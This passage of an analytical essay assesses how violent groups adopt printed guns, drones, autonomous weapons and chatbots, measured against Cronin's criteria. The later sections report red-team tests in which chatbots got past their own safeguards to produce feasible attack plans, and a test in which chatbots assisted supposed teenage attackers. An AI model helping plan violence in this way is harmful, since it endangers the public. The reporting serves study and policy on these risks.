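The record for printed guns consists of scattered cases. In October 2019, a month before Cronin's book came out, a far-right gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade weapons, some of which had 3D-printed parts. The weapons jammed repeatedly. He killed two people, and might have killed many more with a factory-made rifle. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, some resistance fighters made printed carbines, and many moved on to conventional rifles once they could capture or buy them. American police said the man they arrested for the December 2024 killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson was carrying a partly 3D-printed pistol.

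Violent non-state actors do use printed guns, but far less widely than drones. Cronin's criteria explain part of the difference, since a gun that the user must build is neither simple nor sold off the shelf. A more important reason is probably that most people who want to shoot someone can get a better gun. In Rogers's account, adopters first compare a new technology with the alternatives, a comparison that Cronin's criteria leave out. Quadcopters gave rebels air power for the first time, while a printed gun is usually a worse version of something they could already get. Printed guns make most sense where ordinary guns are scarce, as they were for Myanmar's new fighters in 2021.

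3D printing has mattered more for drones than for guns. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in December 2024, printed components in its own drone workshops. In 2023 British police arrested a PhD student for using a 3D printer to build an attack drone for the Islamic State. Paterson and Khalil judge that printing makes drones cheaper and easier to modify but does not transform what they can do. This fits well with Cronin's criterion that a technology should be part of a cluster.

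### Guns and bombs

The main alternative to Cronin's forecast is the view she set out to question, that terrorists stick to guns and bombs. They have good reason to, since an attacker whose weapon fails may lose months of work and go to prison. Cronin asked whether this preference would last, and so conceded that it still held when she wrote.

It still describes most attacks. ACLED recorded more than 185,000 violent events in 2025, including those involving governments. The 149 drone attacks in Colombia are few by comparison, and ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 by insurgents across Africa, almost three times the previous year's total. Even attackers who own drones often prefer to kill with other weapons. The gunman who murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 had scouted them with a drone. One of the men who tried to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 also scouted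 the site with a drone, then used a rifle.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns the share of attacks and the other concerns growth. Armed quadcopters are also used to deliver bombs. JNIM mostly uses its drones to drop improvised explosives, which insurgents have buried beside roads for decades. Someone who expected only guns and bombs would have been right about which weapons kill people, but would have missed that drones extended insurgents' reach, which armies in the Sahel have had to take seriously.

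Drones have also not been especially deadly. Haugstvedt found a mean of 0.79 deaths per attack across the 623 attacks for which he had figures. Two of these, in which the attackers also fired missiles, account for at least 200 of the 494 deaths, and without them the mean falls to about 0.47. Half of all the attacks were on military targets, so a low death toll does not show that they failed. A drone that keeps soldiers under cover or damages a parked aircraft may have done what its owner wanted.

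### Which groups adopt drones

Many armed groups that could buy a commercial quadcopter never adopted one. The drone's properties can't alone explain why some groups adopted it and others didn't, because its weight and controls are much the same for every buyer.

Chávez and Swed (2024), in *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, tested which characteristics of armed non-state groups predicted that a group would have a drone programme. They built a dataset of 998 groups active between 1995 and 2019, and counted programmes for surveillance or propaganda as well as those for attacks. Ties to other groups were the strongest predictor. Sponsorship by Iran was also significant, which supports part of the earlier literature. Drug-trafficking groups and groups that attacked more intensively were more likely to adopt drones too.

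Cronin's criteria could not have produced this result. A property that is the same for all 998 groups cannot explain why some adopted drones and others did not. Some of her criteria vary between groups, but only because the groups themselves differ. For example, a drone is more accessible to rebels whose allies know a smuggler, and simpler for those whose allies can teach them to use it.

A spokesman for separatists in Mali told Reuters that Ukrainians had trained them for 30 days outside the country in 2023, and that they first used attack drones about ten months later. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region. According to UN experts, the Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its West African branches.

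Groups with many allies may also be richer or more capable, and allied groups often fight similar enemies in the same places, so they might have bought drones even without those alliances. The data stop in 2019, before most of the groups that ACLED counts had begun using drones. Alliances may matter less now that anyone can watch film from Ukraine of what cheap drones can do.

### Drones that come from governments

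Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9 percent of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data. The Houthis of Yemen account for 431 attacks, compared with 257 for the Islamic State. Hezbollah flew Iranian-made drones over Israel as early as 2004, long before shops sold good quadcopters.

These attacks support the claim that non-state groups want drones, but they are poor evidence that open innovation arms those groups. A long-range drone supplied by a government is not off the shelf, and few groups have such a sponsor. By that standard, the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, which Brown offers as an example of the new danger, should not count as evidence for the theory either. The Houthis claimed the attack, but the United States blamed Iran.

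Excluding every group with ties to Iran would be too strict, because such ties don't prove that Iran supplied a group's drones. Hamas, for example, used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Even with all these groups excluded, about 517 attacks remain up to 2023. The Islamic State carried out half of them, so the evidence for a broad movement was weak at that point. Attacks in Colombia and the Sahel since then have made that evidence much stronger.

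State support still seems to matter for the largest effects. The Houthis were responsible for all the drone attacks on commercial ships in Haugstvedt's data and 88.2 percent of those on civilian airports. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* argues that Hezbollah and Hamas, which are also state-sponsored, drew on their greater resources and expertise to pioneer uses of drones that influenced other groups. Governments helped to spread drones, as they had the Kalashnikov, but this time many of the groups that followed could buy the hardware themselves.

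### The timing of adoption

Cronin's criteria don't cover how long adoption takes or what it looks like while it is under way. In *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, the terrorism scholar Daveed Gartenstein-Ross and his co-authors describe adoption as a curve with four stages.

1. Early adoption: a group tries a new consumer technology and mostly fails.
2. Iteration: companies improve the product for their ordinary customers, and the group benefits from the improvements while it keeps experimenting.
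3. Breakthrough: the group's success rate rises sharply.
4. Competition: companies and governments develop countermeasures, and each side tries to stay ahead of the other.

The curve fits JNIM well. In its first recorded drone attack, in September 2023, a quadcopter dropped two bombs on a rival militia and neither exploded. Three years later the group had carried out 187 drone attacks, so that first failure was a poor guide to what it could learn to do. The second stage also explains how a group with no laboratory can get better weapons every year, since manufacturers competing to sell to hobbyists and film-makers do most of the research.

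There are also signs of the fourth stage. Haugstvedt and a co-author found in 2020 that defenders had intercepted 21 percent of attacks, and for the whole period to 2023 the figure was 37.3 percent. Some of that rise probably reflects more attacks on well-defended countries such as Israel rather than better defences everywhere. Companies have not always moved in the same direction as governments. DJI, the Chinese firm with about 70 percent of the consumer market, announced in November 2025 that it would warn users about restricted areas instead of blocking flights there.

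The curve is a useful corrective to the natural mistake of treating early failures as reassuring. But it is based on technologies that groups eventually mastered, and plenty of bad ideas also begin with failure. It also doesn't specify how long any stage lasts. Seven years later, it is still hard to say whether the jammed guns in Halle were the start of a curve or a dead end.

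## Autonomous weapons and AI: predictions and record

An armed quadcopter usually has a pilot on the ground, but the ninth chapter of *Power to the People* is about machines that depend less and less on one. According to Spindel, in Law and colleagues, Cronin thought non-state actors were unlikely to get or adopt "full artificial intelligence", but wrote that they already used autonomous and semi-autonomous systems and would continue to.

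Autonomy is a matter of degree. At one end, a person controls every movement, as with a simple model aircraft. A consumer quadcopter is more autonomous because it steadies itself in the wind and can fly home on its own. Other machines follow a route or track a target that a person has chosen. At the far end, the machine selects a target and attacks it without human approval.

Cronin's forecast about semi-autonomous systems was safe, since any group with a quadcopter already had one on this scale in 2019. Whether her forecast about full AI was right depends on what "full" means. If it means a machine that can do whatever a person can, nobody had one in 2019, and a terrorist group was never likely to build the first. If it means the best AI of the day, the forecast was wrong, because anyone can now subscribe to the strongest public models. Spindel concluded that violent groups would be in a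 "goldilocks zone", knowing enough to use digital tools but less than the states and companies that develop them. The gap in knowledge remains, but the gap in access is much smaller, since a person can use a model without knowing how to build one.

### Four scenarios

Cronin's scenarios mostly concern physical machines: self-driving cars that deliver bombs, connected devices that attackers take over, swarms of drones, and small robots that kill without an operator.

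The terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke write in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that analysts have long discussed driverless car bombs, but that no terrorist has yet used one. They describe the attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, in which a man inspired by the Islamic State scouted the French Quarter with smart glasses and rented an electric truck through a peer-to-peer service, but drove it into a crowd himself.

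Brown, in Law and colleagues, writes that Cronin also foresaw attackers hacking vehicles and other connected products. Broekaert and Clarke write that attackers might one day take over other people's AI systems. The nearest precedent they give, a mild one, is that Islamic State supporters have long exploited social media recommendation algorithms, which show more of the group's posts to anyone who likes a few.

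Strictly speaking, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that one person can direct many. The dozen drones that flew over Iraqi troops at once in 2017 were therefore not necessarily a swarm. The Islamic State did more than any other group to pioneer armed drones without a state sponsor, but Broekaert and Clarke find no clear evidence that it has used AI-enabled or fully autonomous ones.

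Niccola Milnes and Rida Lyammouri, whom Broekaert and Clarke cite, suggest that JNIM may already be using open-source AI models to help modify its drones in the Sahel. Broekaert and Clarke want more evidence before accepting this. Even if this is true, using AI to help modify drones is still far from having drones that choose their own targets.

Robots that select their own targets are mostly closed technologies, which are not sold to the public. Broekaert and Clarke think that groups might assemble their own, as they did with drones, but that simpler drones may prove better value. There is still some reason for concern because, as Brian Fishman points out in a passage they quote, a group that does not mind hitting the wrong people can make do with less precise targeting, and so with less capable AI. Fishman's point is close to Christensen's account of disruptive products.

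None of the four scenarios had clearly come true by late 2026. Cronin put no date on them, so seven years without such an attack do not refute her. But her criteria would have made a better forecast than her scenarios did. Self-driving cars are expensive and their makers can track them, while autonomous weapons are hard to get and close to the cutting edge. An analyst who had scored both against her list in 2019 would have put them well below the quadcopter.

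### Applying the criteria to chatbots

AI reached the general public through a chatbot, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, three years after Cronin's book came out. She has since spoken about AI in the Association of Marshall Scholars' *The Good Fight*, an undated interview that must be from after mid-2023, because she refers to "Twitter, now X". She says that machine-learning tools can help intelligence agencies sort through massive amounts of data. When the interviewer asks about technology and terrorism, she talks about social media and points out that platforms have cut back their moderation. She does not discuss terrorists' use of chatbots.

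The table below applies Cronin's criteria to products she did not score. It separates hosted chatbots, which run on the developer's computers, from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

| Criterion | Hosted chatbot | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | yes, unless the company closes the account | yes |
| Cheap | yes, often free | yes to download, less so to run a large one |
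| Simple to use | yes | less so, but getting easier |
| Transportable | yes, on any phone with a connection | yes, as a file |
| Concealable | from bystanders yes, from the company no | yes |
| Effective | disputed | disputed, and usually less capable |
| Multiuse | yes | yes |
| Not cutting edge | no, for the best models | mostly yes |
| Off the shelf | yes | partly |
| Part of a cluster | yes: social media, translation, drones | yes: the same, plus other open-source software |
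| Symbolically resonant | hardly | hardly |
| Given to unexpected uses | yes | yes |

"Not cutting edge" is the criterion that most clearly doesn't fit AI. It was based on the idea that violent groups have to wait for complex technology to mature. A hosted chatbot removes the wait, because a company develops the technology and rents out access. If terrorists use the newest models, the criterion is wrong even though the reasoning behind it still holds, because they aren't developing the technology themselves. A better criterion would be that users don't need the inventor's skills, which is nearly the same as the criterion "simple to use".

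Three other criteria need rewording for chatbots, including "transportable" and "concealable." A chatbot doesn't have to be brought to the target, as dynamite does, so "transportable" can mean only that the user can reach it from anywhere. "Concealable" used to mean that an object could be hidden from a guard, but for a chatbot it means that a conversation can be hidden from the company that runs it, and later from the police.

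The rewording of "effective" matters most. Anyone can test how much damage a stick of dynamite does. A chatbot helps a person who then does the damage, or fails to, so examining the chatbot alone can't show how effective it is. Its effectiveness is the difference between what that person achieves with it and what the same person would have achieved with a search engine, a manual or a knowledgeable friend.

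The list has been reworded so much that it no longer has a single meaning. It describes the object that does the harm when applied to weapons, but a popular consumer service when applied to chatbots, and search engines, online maps and video calls would score almost as well. The best answer to Avant's objection was that the list ranks technologies already capable of serious harm. That answer doesn't work for chatbots, because their contribution to harm is what is in dispute.

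In Cronin's defence, she had already stretched her theory beyond weapons before chatbots arrived. Her book gives social media a large place because it helps groups mobilise. Chatbots could plausibly help with mobilisation, by producing propaganda, and with systems integration, by doing some of a planner's work. Brookings' *Democratizing harm* made a similar forecast before ChatGPT, arguing that low-cost, off-the-shelf AI was letting non-state actors do what only well-funded states and the groups they sponsored could do a few years earlier. Applied this broadly, Cronin's criteria predict fairly well that violent people will use chatbots, but not whether they will kill more people as a result.

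### Who has used them

There is strong evidence that Islamic State supporters use generative AI. Broekaert and Clarke followed the group's online channels and saw supporters making propaganda images with AI from about 2023. That August, an unofficial media outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. After the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter, and others argued about whether Islam allowed it. Later videos blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect a ban on imitating living creatures.

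In June 2025 the magazine of the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan told readers that using AI was a personal religious duty. Much of its advice was banal, such as asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest fashion business. A detection tool classified the passage urging readers to adopt AI as AI-written. The magazine soon withdrew the claim about religious duty, and some researchers attributed the withdrawal to ridicule from rival jihadists.

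Supporters have also discussed using chatbots to plan attacks, but Broekaert and Clarke found more discussion than demonstrated results. In April 2025 police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a mosque. Investigators found ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but no imminent plot.

The most direct testimony comes from former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, whom Juelich interviewed in summer 2025 and early 2026 for *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). They told her that the group had begun using AI years earlier. The article's headline summary describes AI as part of the group's combat and daily operations, not just its propaganda.

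These interviews are valuable because former members know things that no researcher can learn from public channels, but their accounts are hard to check. Some interviewees may exaggerate, and people use "AI" loosely. ChatGPT was less than three years old in summer 2025, so "years ago" means either very early adoption or an older tool, such as machine translation. Researchers can learn from interviews that fighters used AI and thought it helped, but not how an attack would have gone without it.

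Lone attackers use chatbots too. According to a news report on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, the man suspected of a deadly shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* opens with a Montreal teenager whom police arrested in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he used AI in the potential planning.

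Cases of attackers using chatbots will become more common whether or not chatbots help them, because some attackers will use any product that is in everyday use, just as nearly all of them now own phones. A chat log in an indictment is good evidence of intent but weak evidence that the chatbot made a difference.

### Whether they add harm

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of the US Congress, secretly tested four of the most popular chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, all four produced feasible attack plans, each in under 12 hours. Two plans were for bombings meant to kill many people, and two for attacks on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) adds that GAO chose the two scenarios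 after talking to experts and assigned the chatbots to them at random. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

This is serious evidence that the safeguards of early 2026 could not stop a determined user, since GAO's prompts triggered them every time and GAO got past them every time. It is weaker evidence of added harm. GAO itself writes that the information "wasn't new", and that the chatbots' contribution was to turn it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring that contribution would require a second team doing the same work without AI, and ideally teams of amateurs as well as professional investigators. Even with a feasible plan, an attacker still has to get the materials, keep the plan secret and go through with it.

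Saving time could still matter a great deal, because a plotter who needs months to prepare may lose interest, confide in the wrong person or attract attention. If chatbots shorten that period, some plots may survive that would otherwise have collapsed, even though the chatbots provided only public information. This is the best argument for taking the GAO result seriously, but nobody has yet tested it on real plots.

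Researchers who doubt the more dramatic warnings mostly accept that terrorists use AI. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that, around the twenty-fifth anniversary of the September 11 attacks, analysts were warning that advanced technologies had created threats as dangerous as those of 2001. Adam Hadley, who runs the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism, was more cautious the year before, saying that terrorists were using AI "to accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities" (quoted in ADF Magazine, 2026). But in July 2025 he also warned that automated creation of tens of thousands of propaganda accounts was not far off.

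Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, takes a similar view for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning, and to strengthen counterterrorism, but not to transform terrorism overnight. This is an expert forecast, not a measurement, but it fits what researchers have observed so far. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI propaganda had enlarged the Islamic State's audience or won it more recruits.

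Broekaert and Clarke acknowledge a weakness in the doubters' case. Governments don't publicise many of the plots they foil, and investigators rarely release everything about the ones that succeed. Known cases would therefore be few whether AI made little difference or made a difference that outsiders could not see.

A record of small attacks provides little evidence about rare catastrophes. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as still to come and gives nine falsifiable predictions about how it may happen. Cronin's forecasts would be easier to judge if she had also stated them in falsifiable form.

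### Makers who can watch

Spindel noticed that the maker of a connected product can stay involved long after selling it, a change that could not be seen in the histories of dynamite and the Kalashnikov. Alfred Nobel did not collect information about the people who used his dynamite, but DJI's drones sent location data back to the manufacturer at every launch, and the US military stopped using them in 2017.

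Cronin's book contains a version of this idea, which she calls the "new feudalism". She explains in Law and colleagues that companies in effect lend people their products, because they keep the software and go on collecting data. She presents this as a loss of freedom for consumers, but she could have said more about how it also limits terrorists' freedom.

A hosted chatbot is the extreme case of this arrangement because the user never possesses the model. Every question passes through the company's computers, and the company can refuse to answer, close the account or call the police. No government or manufacturer could have withdrawn dynamite in this way from a bomber who already had some. Hosted chatbots are an odd hybrid under Cronin's definitions, since the public has access, as in an open revolution, but only for as long as the company permits it.

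How much safety this brings depends on how companies use their power. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* describes a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as teenagers planning violence and questioned ten chatbots. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. One of the other two actively discouraged the supposed attacker 76 percent of the time. Since the products do much the same job, such a wide gap probably reflects how much effort their makers put into refusals.

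Monitoring users is not enough to prevent attacks either. Before the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, OpenAI's staff flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT, and the company banned the account but did not alert the police. beSpacific reports that months later the same user allegedly killed eight people and injured at least 25. Nobel could not have made the same mistake because he would not have known about such a user. But requiring companies to report every alarming conversation would overwhelm the police with reports about novelists, worried parents and teenagers showing off, and would put much of private life under surveillance. OpenAI has since announced a gentler measure that directs users to support if they show signs of radicalisation.

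Each company in the GAO tests had some sign that something was wrong. A real plotter who took the same approach would have left a trail, as the teenager in Vienna did, but it is unclear whether anyone would have followed it in time.

The developer of an open-weight model is in a position much closer to Nobel's. Once someone has downloaded the model, the developer cannot see what users ask it, close an account or take the file back. Broekaert and Clarke quote an Islamic State supporter who recommended local models because a company like OpenAI "may report you to the feds". The developer's main chance to prevent misuse comes before release, when it decides what the model can do and whether to publish it.

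Terrorists therefore have to choose between hosted chatbots, which are simpler and usually more capable, and open-weight models, which are easier to hide. Cronin's criteria describe this choice but cannot settle it, because they are not weighted against each other. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro, whose book *The Terrorists' Dilemma* Broekaert and Clarke discuss, offers a better guide. Time that a group spends staying hidden is time it cannot spend planning attacks. Careless lone attackers will probably keep using whatever is on their phones, where someone might notice them. Organised groups have more to lose and more people to share the work, so they are more likely to use open-weight models. As those models become easier to run, staying hidden will take less time, and companies' ability to watch their own customers will protect the public less.
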